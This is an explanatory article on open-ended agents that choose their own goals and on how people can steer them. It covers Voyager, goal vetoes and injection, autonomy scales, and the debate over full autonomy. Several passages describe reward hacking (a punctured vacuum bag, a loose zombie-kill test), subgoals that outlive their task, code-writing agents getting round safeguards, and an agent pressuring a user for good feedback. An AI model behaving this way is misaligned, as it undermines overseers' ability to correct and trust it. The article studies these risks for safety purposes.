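# Safety and human steerability of open-ended agents that set their own goals

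## How an agent sets its own goals

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) is an AI system that generates, chooses and pursues its own goals. Most AI systems instead try to carry out a task that a person supplies. An autotelic agent starts with an environment, and often a broad instruction to explore it, then selects what to practise or attempt next. Researchers build such agents partly because they hope to create an open-ended system, one that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable.

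In many recent agents, a language model writes the goals in ordinary sentences. This matters for safety because a person who reads "Craft 1 stone pickaxe" can predict what the agent will do next, and can object or suggest something else. Whether the prediction is right and the objection has any effect depends on how the rest of the agent works.

### Policies, rewards and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (its situation), takes an action and receives a reward, a number scoring what happened. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually less, so that later rewards count for less. In this basic form, an engineer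 writes a single reward function, which defines one task.

In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes a goal as well as a state as input and outputs an action, so a robot arm facing a red block and a blue block will reach for one or the other depending on its current goal. Practice on one goal also helps with others, because an arm that has learned to grip the red block has learned most of what it needs to grip the blue one.

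*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures whether or how far the agent has achieved it. The description might be a set of coordinates, a target image or a sentence. With coordinates, the function can use a simple distance, giving a reward of 1 if a block ends up close enough to the target and 0 otherwise. With a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one", the function has to be some kind of classifier that takes in the situation and returns yes or no.

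According to the survey, a goal's meaning depends on both the achievement test and the policy. Two agents could therefore describe their goals with the same words, "tidy the room", and have different goals, because one agent's test is passed whenever the floor is empty and the other's requires the toys to be in the cupboard.

Language is still an attractive format for the goal description, mainly because people can read and write it. A supervisor could neither understand a goal encoded as a few hundred numbers nor write a new one in that format. Sentences can also express goals that a target position cannot, such as sorting objects by size or opening one door only after another. Because words can be recombined, an agent that has learned "grow" and "blue" separately can form a goal it has never tried. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues,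 2023), which introduces a kitchen-world agent named LMA3, argues that language also has a cultural advantage, because it already carries goals people care about, which an agent learning in isolation is unlikely to arrive at. These are all advantages of the description, and the achievement test may still be a neural network that is no easier to read than any other.

### The goal-setting loop

Autotelic agents differ a good deal in their parts, but most run some version of the same cycle.

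1. The goal generator proposes one or more goals. It may draw on a fixed list, recombine old goals or query a language model.
2. The agent chooses a goal from the candidates, at random or by some measure of which would be most useful to practise.
3. The policy attempts the goal for a limited number of steps.
4. The achievement test judges the result.
5. The agent stores what it learned, by updating its policy, saving a piece of code or adding a line to a record of successes and failures.

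The generator then proposes goals again, and what the agent has stored changes what it can attempt. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a curriculum the agent makes for itself, from easier goals to harder ones, until it has mastered whatever is achievable.

An agent can learn from failed attempts through hindsight relabelling, which treats a failure at one goal as a success at another. For example, if a robot tries to push a block into the left corner but leaves it in the middle of the table, the agent records a success at "push the block to the middle" and learns from that. This makes learning much faster, but it also means the agent can train on goals that differ from the ones it announced.

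The choice in step 2 matters most when the goal space is large. A common guide is learning progress, the change in an agent's success rate at a goal over a recent stretch of practice. An agent that follows it practises most where the change is largest. Suppose success at growing a plant rose from 20% to 50%, while success at picking up a cup stayed at 95% and success at an impossible goal stayed at 0%. Learning progress would be 0.30 for the plant and zero for the other two, so the agent would spend most of its further practice on the plant.

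Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, tested how well this works when there are too many goals to measure one by one. Their small text world had 25,000 goals written in language, of which 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water. About 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. The agent had 500,000 attempts. Spread evenly, that would be 20 per goal, with 80% of attempts going to impossible goals. A language model predicted the agent's success at each goal from its wording, so results on one goal also changed the estimates for similar ones. The agent then sampled goals in proportion to the absolute change in predicted success, and picked some at random. Using the absolute change sends the agent back to goals it has begun to forget.

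Gaven and colleagues' method was the only one without expert help to reach at least 90% success in every category of achievable goal. A rival method learned faster, but it used groupings drawn up by experts, with all the impossible goals in a group of their own. The language model therefore replaced much of the human knowledge about which goals belong together. The agent was small and its world was artificial, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising to real-world settings.

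### Voyager, a worked example

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to run nearly every step of the loop. Their agent played Minecraft, a video game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and craft tools in tiers of wood, stone, iron and diamond. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned was stored as text and code outside the model.

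The cycle began with what Wang and colleagues called the automatic curriculum. A prompt gave GPT-4 an overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's inventory, surroundings, health, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning and a single short task, such as mining a given number of blocks. In a separate call, GPT-4 wrote a program to carry out the task. The game ran the program and returned any errors, and GPT-4 revised the code for up to four rounds.

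After each round, a separate GPT-4 call, the self-verification step, used the task and the agent's current state to check whether the agent had succeeded, and gave advice if it had not. Voyager stored successful programs in a skill library, indexed by written descriptions of what they did, and retrieved the five most relevant for each new task. It put unsuccessful tasks on the failed list, and the curriculum could return to them later.

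Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier design in the comparison. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

- With tasks drawn at random from 101 items that Voyager had been able to obtain, the number of items discovered fell by 93%, which on a base of 63 leaves four or five. Many tasks were too hard out of order.
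- Without self-verification it fell by 73%, to about 17. The agent had lost its means of telling when to retry and when to move on.
- Without the skill library Voyager did well early and levelled off later. In a fresh world with unfamiliar tasks, it needed 26 to 36 rounds on average where the full system needed 18 to 21.

The first of these numbers shows only that the order of goals matters, and a random order is easy to beat. A fairer test would compare self-chosen goals with goals chosen by a person. Wang and colleagues did try a hand-written curriculum, which also fell short, but it was a list of ten steps for getting one diamond, so it was unlikely to lead the agent to 63 kinds of item. There were also few runs. The full system made a diamond tool in one run of three, and the version without a library never did.

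The curriculum and the verifier also made mistakes. The curriculum sometimes proposed goals that are impossible in the game, such as crafting a copper sword. The verifier sometimes missed a success, for instance by not treating spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Its test could also be looser than the stated goal. One worked example in its prompt accepts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie. By that reasoning, an agent already carrying rotten flesh would pass without killing one.

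The direction of Voyager's goals came partly from what people had written about Minecraft and partly from its prompt. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover tools, illustrates the first influence with the same zombie example. An agent that wants rotten flesh has to come across a zombie, realise that zombies drop it, and kill one. GPT-4 had already learned the middle step from its training data, so Voyager didn't need to discover it. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project that builds on the design, notes that the curriculum prompt itself centres on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

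Voyager did not use learning progress either. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager's stored skills change what it does, but that no component predicts how the world will respond and then picks actions based on what the agent would learn from them. That description seems fair. Voyager's next task came from GPT-4's judgment of what would be novel and feasible. A supervisor can log and adjust a number like learning progress, but can reach a language model's judgment only through its prompt or its training.

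Later systems use the same cycle with different components. *SIMA 2* (2025) is an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model sets it tasks that look achievable from the current state and scores its attempts, and the agent builds a dataset of its own experience.

The strength of the underlying model makes a large difference. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 for writing code cut Voyager's discoveries by a factor of 5.7. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 steps in three text environments with no task and counted how many predefined places, objects and possible actions they found. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%, GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, and three small open models covered between 22% and 31%. Training one of the small models only to complete tasks lowered its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. These agents didn't have to state goals as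 they explored, so the result bears only indirectly on goal-setting, but it suggests that getting better at assigned work doesn't automatically make an agent better at directing itself.

### Where a person can act

A person can intervene in the loop at five points: the starting instructions, the proposed goals, the choice among them, the test of whether a goal has been achieved, and the memory.

Voyager steers its agent mostly through the starting prompt, which sets an overall aim and rules out whole classes of goals. The prompt tells GPT-4 never to suggest building a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring. It also excludes all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, because the verifier cannot see the screen to check them. These bans are written into the prompt, and the published pseudocode sends each proposed goal straight to the code-writing step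 without checking it against them.

A veto would go in that gap, letting a person or a rule reject any proposed goal before the agent pursued it. Goal injection, in which a person adds a goal the agent had not proposed, acts at the same point. Wang and colleagues demonstrated a strong form of it by letting people take over Voyager's curriculum and break a large construction into small steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal (a gateway to another region of the game), though it could not see either.

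Reweighting changes how often an agent chooses each goal without removing any of them. For example, suppose an agent samples goals in proportion to learning progress, which is 0.30 for growing plants and 0.20 for feeding animals. Ignoring random picks, it will choose plants 60% of the time. If a person doubles the weight on feeding animals, the split becomes 43% plants and 57% animals. Voyager has no weights to adjust in this way, because GPT-4 proposes one task and the agent pursues it. Anyone who wanted more of one kind of goal would have to ask for it in the prompt, which might not change the proportions.

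People can also carry out the achievement test themselves. In the building demonstration, they told Voyager what was wrong with the shape of a structure so that it could revise its code. Changing the test is a powerful way to intervene because it changes the goal, but it is easy to overlook because the goal's wording stays the same. If the verifier had checked for a record of combat instead of rotten flesh, the goal would still have been worded "Kill 1 zombie".

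Memory is the last place where a person could intervene. Voyager's is unusually easy to inspect because it is a collection of named programs with plain descriptions, which a person could read, edit or delete. These programs can change what an agent is able to do. AutoGPT, an earlier agent that breaks a large goal into smaller ones, failed all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar crafting tasks, but succeeded in four of twelve when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library. Deleting a program may not remove the ability for good, because GPT-4 could write the program again when a similar task came up. An agent like *SIMA 2* keeps a dataset of its attempts, which a person could screen before using it for training. After training, it is much harder to change one part of what an agent has learned. In the agent that Gaven and colleagues trained, what it learned about growing carnivores is spread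 through the same weights as what it learned about plants.

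## Degrees of freedom in choosing goals

Agents that set goals differ in how much of each goal they choose. GPT-4 wrote Voyager's tasks, but people wrote the overall aim that those tasks served, and other designs leave the agent more to decide, or less. One way to order agents is by what a person supplies:

1. A person sets the objective and the agent makes its own subgoals. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps rewriting computer programs to raise a score that people have defined. It can choose which candidate to work on next, but not what makes one program better than another.
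2. A person sets a theme and the agent proposes tasks within it. AutoDiscovery, a system for scientific research, starts from datasets that people supply, with no research question, and decides which hypotheses to test.
3. The agent sets its own goals and a person can override them. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task.
4. The agent sets goals with no task at all, as the Eko agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) do on their virtual island.

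Voyager belongs on the second rung with AutoDiscovery. Most agents in everyday use are on the first rung. OpenClaw, the case study in *ASTELD* (2026), can break down a complex goal and carry it out from start to finish, but its user specifies the goal.

The order is rough because the ladder combines who wrote the goal with whether anyone can overrule it. An agent could choose every goal freely and still obey a veto, while another could be impossible to stop even though a person wrote its goal.

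### Goal autonomy in 1995

Researchers separated choosing a goal from pursuing it long before language models. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy, or freedom in how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, or having goals of one's own. Castelfranchi also argued that an agent is always autonomous from somebody in particular. Voyager, for example, is largely autonomous from a person watching the game, but much less so from whoever writes its prompt.

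An agent with motivational autonomy can adopt other people's goals, but only if it has a motive to do so. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) applied this even to orders, which such an agent can choose to violate. This is a problem for a supervisor, because goal injection would work only if the agent already had some reason to go along with it.

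*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives a stricter definition. An object has attributes and possible actions, and an agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about. Even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, a desire or preference that can generate goals but doesn't itself describe a state of the world. For example, greed is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

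Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot with three motivations, which are fitting tyres to cars, keeping its power up and avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it drops the tyres and generates a goal of recharging. They count this robot as autonomous because it generates its own goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them. They disagree with Castelfranchi about degrees of autonomy, holding that an agent is either autonomous or not.

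The robot qualifies as autonomous even though somebody installed its motivation to fit tyres and it does just what the factory wants. Voyager would arguably qualify too, since "discover as many diverse things as possible" works like a motivation in that it specifies no particular state of the game and generates one goal after another. The definition separates agents that generate goals from agents that only receive them well, but it doesn't measure how much freedom an agent has in generating its goals.

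### Scales that measure supervision

Many recent schemes grade something other than an agent's freedom to choose goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. At level 5, the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only read the activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

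The user chose the topic at every level, so an agent can reach the top of this scale while staying on the first rung of the ladder. Conversely, an agent that thought up all its own projects could score very low if it asked before starting each one, because a level 1 agent may suggest actions as long as it waits for approval. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a scheme for supply chains, explicitly makes the same assumption that the human owns the goal at every level.

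Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate autonomy and goal choice on separate scales. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, where a system depends entirely on whoever directs it, to A.5, where it works without oversight or control. Goal choice is part of their goal complexity scale, whose top level, GC.5, covers agents that generate their own goals in an unbounded way. They rated four systems, including the Go program AlphaGo (A.3, GC.2) and a Waymo driverless car (A.4, GC.4), and none reached GC.5.

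This separation is useful, but GC.5 also requires everything the lower levels do, including the ability to balance many difficult subgoals. An agent that thinks up simple goals for itself, such as crafting one stone pickaxe, has no obvious place on the scale. Choosing a goal and handling a complicated one are different abilities, and Voyager was better at choosing goals than the scale allows for.

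Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, judges autonomy by whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, not by where its goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation to act on a person's behalf, which that person can revoke. An agent under no mandate is autonomous, even if its goals came from outside. Ferreira's example is an agent that learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaGo learned partly in this way, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it only in the middle of their autonomy scale, because people start and supervise its games.

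*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades goal formation directly, from 0 to 5, with separate scores for when a user has engaged the system and when it is idle. To score 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which means it still does something that comes from its own internal state after every prompt, schedule and outside event is removed. The coding agent Claude Code and the general task agent Manus each scored 3 for goal formation during a task and 0 between tasks. Of the six systems graded, only the companion system Airi scored 4 when idle.

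The Airi result is weak evidence because Presgraves built Airi, was the only rater, and scored the other five systems mostly from documentation. The test itself is more useful, but it is hard to apply to systems that run in a loop. Presgraves allows a clock that only wakes the system, provided that what the system then does comes from its own state. Voyager's loop asks GPT-4 for a new task every cycle, and raters could reasonably disagree about whether that request only wakes the system or also tells it what to do.

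### When a subgoal outlives its task

The first rung of the ladder depends on a clear difference between goals and subgoals. Leaving subgoals to an agent seems fairly safe because, as Castelfranchi put it in the 2011 lecture, a means gets its value from its end. If the end is gone, the agent should stop pursuing the means. One way to test this is to finish or cancel the task and see whether the agent still pursues the subgoal.

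Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent decides to keep a monitoring program running while it works. During the job, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it treats monitoring as a means or as an end in itself. A week after the repair, the agent is still restarting the program whenever it crashes, and there are at least three possible explanations for this.

The agent may still be running the monitor because it was never told to stop. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, such as a car reaching its destination, from invariant goals, such as driving safely throughout the journey. An agent can set aside a transient goal once it has reached it, but keeping a monitor running has no end point, so it continues until the agent or a person cancels it. The agent may also have found another use for the monitor in a later task. Or monitoring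 may have become an end in itself, which Castelfranchi lists among the ways an agent can acquire new goals.

An expiry date on every subgoal would fix the first problem. It might not fix the third, because the agent could propose monitoring again after the date passed. Explicitly cancelling the subgoal when no other task is under way would help to tell the cases apart. If the agent then starts monitoring again, it has a goal that nobody gave it, even though the supervisor approved every step of the original job.

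The test doesn't work when the parent goal never ends. Voyager could never finish discovering diverse things, so all its tasks were subgoals of that aim. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* argues that a system prompt constrains an agent's goals even if it only tells the agent to "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". On a strict reading, almost every agent is on the first rung, because somebody wrote its prompt.

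A better measure of an agent's freedom is how far the parent goal narrows its choice of subgoals. "Get a diamond" rules out most of what a Minecraft player could do and lets a supervisor judge whether a subgoal helped, while "Discover diverse things" rules out very little. The distinction between goal and subgoal is fairly clear for specific tasks that can end, but it becomes less clear as the instruction gets vaguer.

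### Sampling and curiosity

An agent can choose its own goals without being able to tell which would teach it the most. Amayuelas and colleagues argue in their position paper that this is true of most language-model agents, which sample options but are not yet curious. These agents do explore by trying things and seeing what happens, but the variety comes from drawing several outputs from the same model, for instance by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random. The agents add new observations to the model's context, the text it is working from, but the model itself doesn't change.

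Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the current attempt because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

Open-ended curiosity adds a fifth condition, that the agent itself decides what to investigate.

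One example is an agent studying a new material. A sampling agent generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for each possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them.

According to Amayuelas and colleagues, the WorldLLM system meets the first four conditions without changing its language model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them as results come in, and acts where its predictions have been poor. People still define the range of hypotheses it can consider. AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth condition. It records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis to be before and after an experiment, and favours lines of inquiry that change this rating a lot.

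Curiosity and freedom to choose goals therefore don't always occur together. WorldLLM is curious within limits that people set, while Voyager proposes its own tasks without predicting what it would learn from them. An agent's lack of curiosity shouldn't reassure a supervisor much, since an agent that only samples goals can still come up with one nobody wants.

One objection is that a language model's predictions improve as its context fills up. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. Their first point is stronger than their second, which depends on a choice of definition, because an agent whose context lasted for a whole project could behave curiously throughout.

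The paper bases its verdicts on published designs and reports no new experiments. Where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They suggest tests that could settle such cases. In one, researchers would offer an agent two actions about equally useful for its task, then check whether it prefers the more informative one and whether that preference disappears when they remove the learning signal.

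### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that developers should not build agents at the highest of five levels of autonomy. The levels are based on what a model controls within a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model picks between branches, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

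Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at agents that write their own code because developers of the first four kinds of agent still control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that its developers never foresaw, and might get around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They judged that it adds to the risk for nine of them and brings both risks and benefits for the other five. They concluded that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

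These are reasoned judgments based on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, not measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm.

"Full autonomy" here also depends little on who chose the goal. The sample code for the top level starts from a user's request. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs for assigned work could qualify, while an agent that chose its own goals but could only use a fixed set of game moves would not. Still, much of the reasoning also applies to goals. Developers can't foresee every goal an open-ended agent will write, just as they can't foresee every program, and Mitchell and colleagues ultimately want people to keep the ability to say "no".

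The best reply is that containment and real supervision matter more than the level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that full autonomy is undesirable, except in a system whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. Feng and colleagues suggest it might be justified in cases such as a closed simulation, or material so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors. They also point out that an agent needing only a quick click from its user before it can earn money is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A ban on full autonomy could therefore leave much of the risk in place at the level below.

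The reply succeeds for contained research. Voyager wrote and ran its own code inside a video game, where a bad goal could do little harm, and researchers learned from it. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument about agents with access to the outside world. Feng and colleagues themselves accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note the concern that highly capable agents could escape containment.

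The point about worthless approval is an argument for better supervision, and one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples shows that supervisors need more than one source of information. In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Someone who had seen only the first computer's report would have had no good reason to reject it.

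## The argument that open-ended learning is necessary and hard to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues saw no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. One possible benefit is that such agents could keep learning without a person deciding each step. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that AI cannot surpass people across a wide range of tasks without open-ended learning. They also accept that people would find such a system hard to understand and direct. Both claims rest mainly on definitions and reasoning, with few experiments.

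### A definition built around an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer, which could be a person, a group or another AI system. The system being observed produces a series of artifacts, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An artifact can be almost anything, such as an aircraft design, a scientific paper or a policy for playing a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

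- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, there is always a less predictable artifact still to come.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier artifacts always improves the prediction of a given later one.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, its average loss stops rising. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help it predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

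Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a series of aircraft designs, which might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't learn from them or an alien that already knows them all. They count AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variations, as open-ended only for about a month of training, because its new abilities began to level off after that.

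Neither condition involves goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its training kept producing policies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. Yet AlphaGo's only aim was to win at Go. An open-ended system therefore doesn't have to be autotelic, and an argument that AI must be open-ended doesn't by itself show that it must choose its own goals.

### Why a fixed dataset might not be enough

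By superhuman intelligence, Hughes and colleagues mean AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Their argument that it must be open-ended, and that training on existing data won't produce it, goes roughly like this:

1. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that outdid them across the board would have to invent too.
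2. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can learn what the dataset contains. The patterns must be learnable, because the model learned them. Once the observer has learned them as well, the model has nothing new to offer.
3. A bigger dataset is unlikely to solve the problem. Inventing means adjusting to what one has already produced, and written records seldom show clearly how ideas developed.
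4. A superhuman AI will therefore have to create much of its own data, by proposing ideas, testing them against some source of evidence and building on the results.

Step 1 is persuasive that superhuman AI must be able to discover things, but it doesn't establish that the discoveries must be endless or that people will understand them, as the definition requires. A system could make discoveries that no person was able to follow. It would be superhuman but not open-ended for people, because they couldn't learn from it. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence, and note that an average Go player eventually stops being able to learn from a superhuman program's style. A system could also surpass people at every task they now care about and then stop improving.

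Step 2 applies to a model that never changes and works alone. Hughes and colleagues mention two ways around it. Developers can retrain the model on new data, or the model can combine ideas in its context in new ways if something outside it checks which combinations are valid. Step 3 is a claim about efficiency. Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset good enough to train a superhuman AI could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it in advance.

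New data may also matter less than step 4 suggests. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. Byrnes breaks such learning into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Selection is easy to automate in chess or formal mathematics, where a program can check the result with certainty. No such program exists for law, military strategy or running a business, where people rely on their sense of whether an idea makes sense. An open-ended learner needs some way to judge its own ideas, and experiments are only one way.

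### The forecast of a plateau

Hughes and colleagues (2024) predicted that the gains from training ever larger models on data collected in advance would soon level off. Silver and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", though they gave no measurement of the slowdown. They argued that developers had already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong agent, or soon would.

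Their better evidence is about what experience can add. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI models have improved quickly since 2024, but this neither refutes nor confirms the forecast that progress from passive data alone would plateau. Developers now also train leading models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, so it is hard to tell how far passive data alone would have taken them. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI would learn from experience, but still thought that language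 models owed most of their abilities to their initial training on text. The more modest version of the prediction, that developers would want something beyond human data, has held up well.

Learning from experience also doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user still sets a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network turns the goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback adjusts the reward over time. Hughes and colleagues list agents that set their own goals as one of several possible routes to open-ended learning, with Voyager as an early example. The case for self-chosen goals is therefore weaker than the case for learning from experience. Self-chosen goals may be a good way to generate useful experience when people can't write enough tasks, but this doesn't show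 that they are necessary.

### From the designer's aim to the agent's

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe how an open-ended system can depart from what its designer wanted. They separate three levels:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer actually wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards or selects for.
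- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn.

In ordinary machine learning, people usually translate the ideal objective directly into an explicit incentive. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. This can still go wrong. A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt can learn to puncture its bag so that it can collect the same dirt again. Voyager's loose test for killing a zombie had a similar flaw.

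In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about what conditions will lead to something good. For example, a designer might reward novelty in the hope that intelligence will eventually appear. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products. There is more room for error because the designer never specifies what they want.

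Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their case study. Evolution had no designer, so they treat it as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was for organisms to survive and reproduce. The agents it produced have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to lead to survival and reproduction fairly reliably but do so less reliably now that people have contraception and plentiful food. Ecoffet and colleagues note that more people in rich countries die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

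They don't regard this divergence as simply a failure. Love, justice and creativity matter to people partly because people don't spend all their effort on reproducing. An open-ended system might likewise produce agents that are better for not following its explicit incentives too closely. But people are the agents that evolution produced, and they judge the result by their own values. A supervisor of open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, with no guarantee of liking what the agents came to value.

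Evolution is also only one case, and Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it is a bad analogy for AI training. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards once culture let people pass on what they had learned. Before that, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Current AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* draws on Byrnes's review to suggest that the real parallel is a lack of supervision. Byrnes imagines an intelligent designer who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. If that is the right comparison, evolution is a better guide to agents left running alone for long periods than to models that developers check throughout training.

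Ecoffet and colleagues also describe mixed results from past attempts to steer living things. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape the products of an open-ended process even after they have evolved. Releasing cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem it was meant to solve. One difference is that breeders select again in every generation, while a released species spreads on its own.

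### Creativity and control

All of these papers discuss the tension between creativity and control. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The agency would probably hold back invention, while the free society might publish a better way to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

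*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adds that control can weaken over time. An open-ended agent gains new skills and changes its surroundings, so a rule that worked early on may not cover what the agent can do later. For instance, a ban on certain tools would do little once the agent had learned to build substitutes.

Silver and Sutton think much of the value of experience lies in strategies that "might never occur to a human". Byrnes replies that when an agent carries out long-term plans that people don't understand, its capability and its danger come from the same source. A fitness agent might discover an excellent exercise programme, or it might find that attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker earns a higher reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could correct such mistakes, though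 they don't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable agent could raise its reward by pressuring the user into giving good feedback. This is a concern for an agent that can act widely in the world and plan around attempts to correct it, but not for one that can only recommend exercises.

Control doesn't always reduce creativity, however. Some guidance helps a search, as Voyager's poor results with random tasks showed. Hughes and colleagues point out that an undirected system might spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins, so people need to steer it for usefulness as well as safety. They say no one has yet worked out how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards a chosen objective while keeping it open-ended.

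### How unpredictable an open-ended system has to be

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues and conclude that unpredictability is built into open-ended AI. They assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. The novelty condition then implies that, given what an observer knows at time t, any artifact will eventually be followed by one that seems less likely. A supervisor who approves a system today therefore can't foresee everything it will produce.

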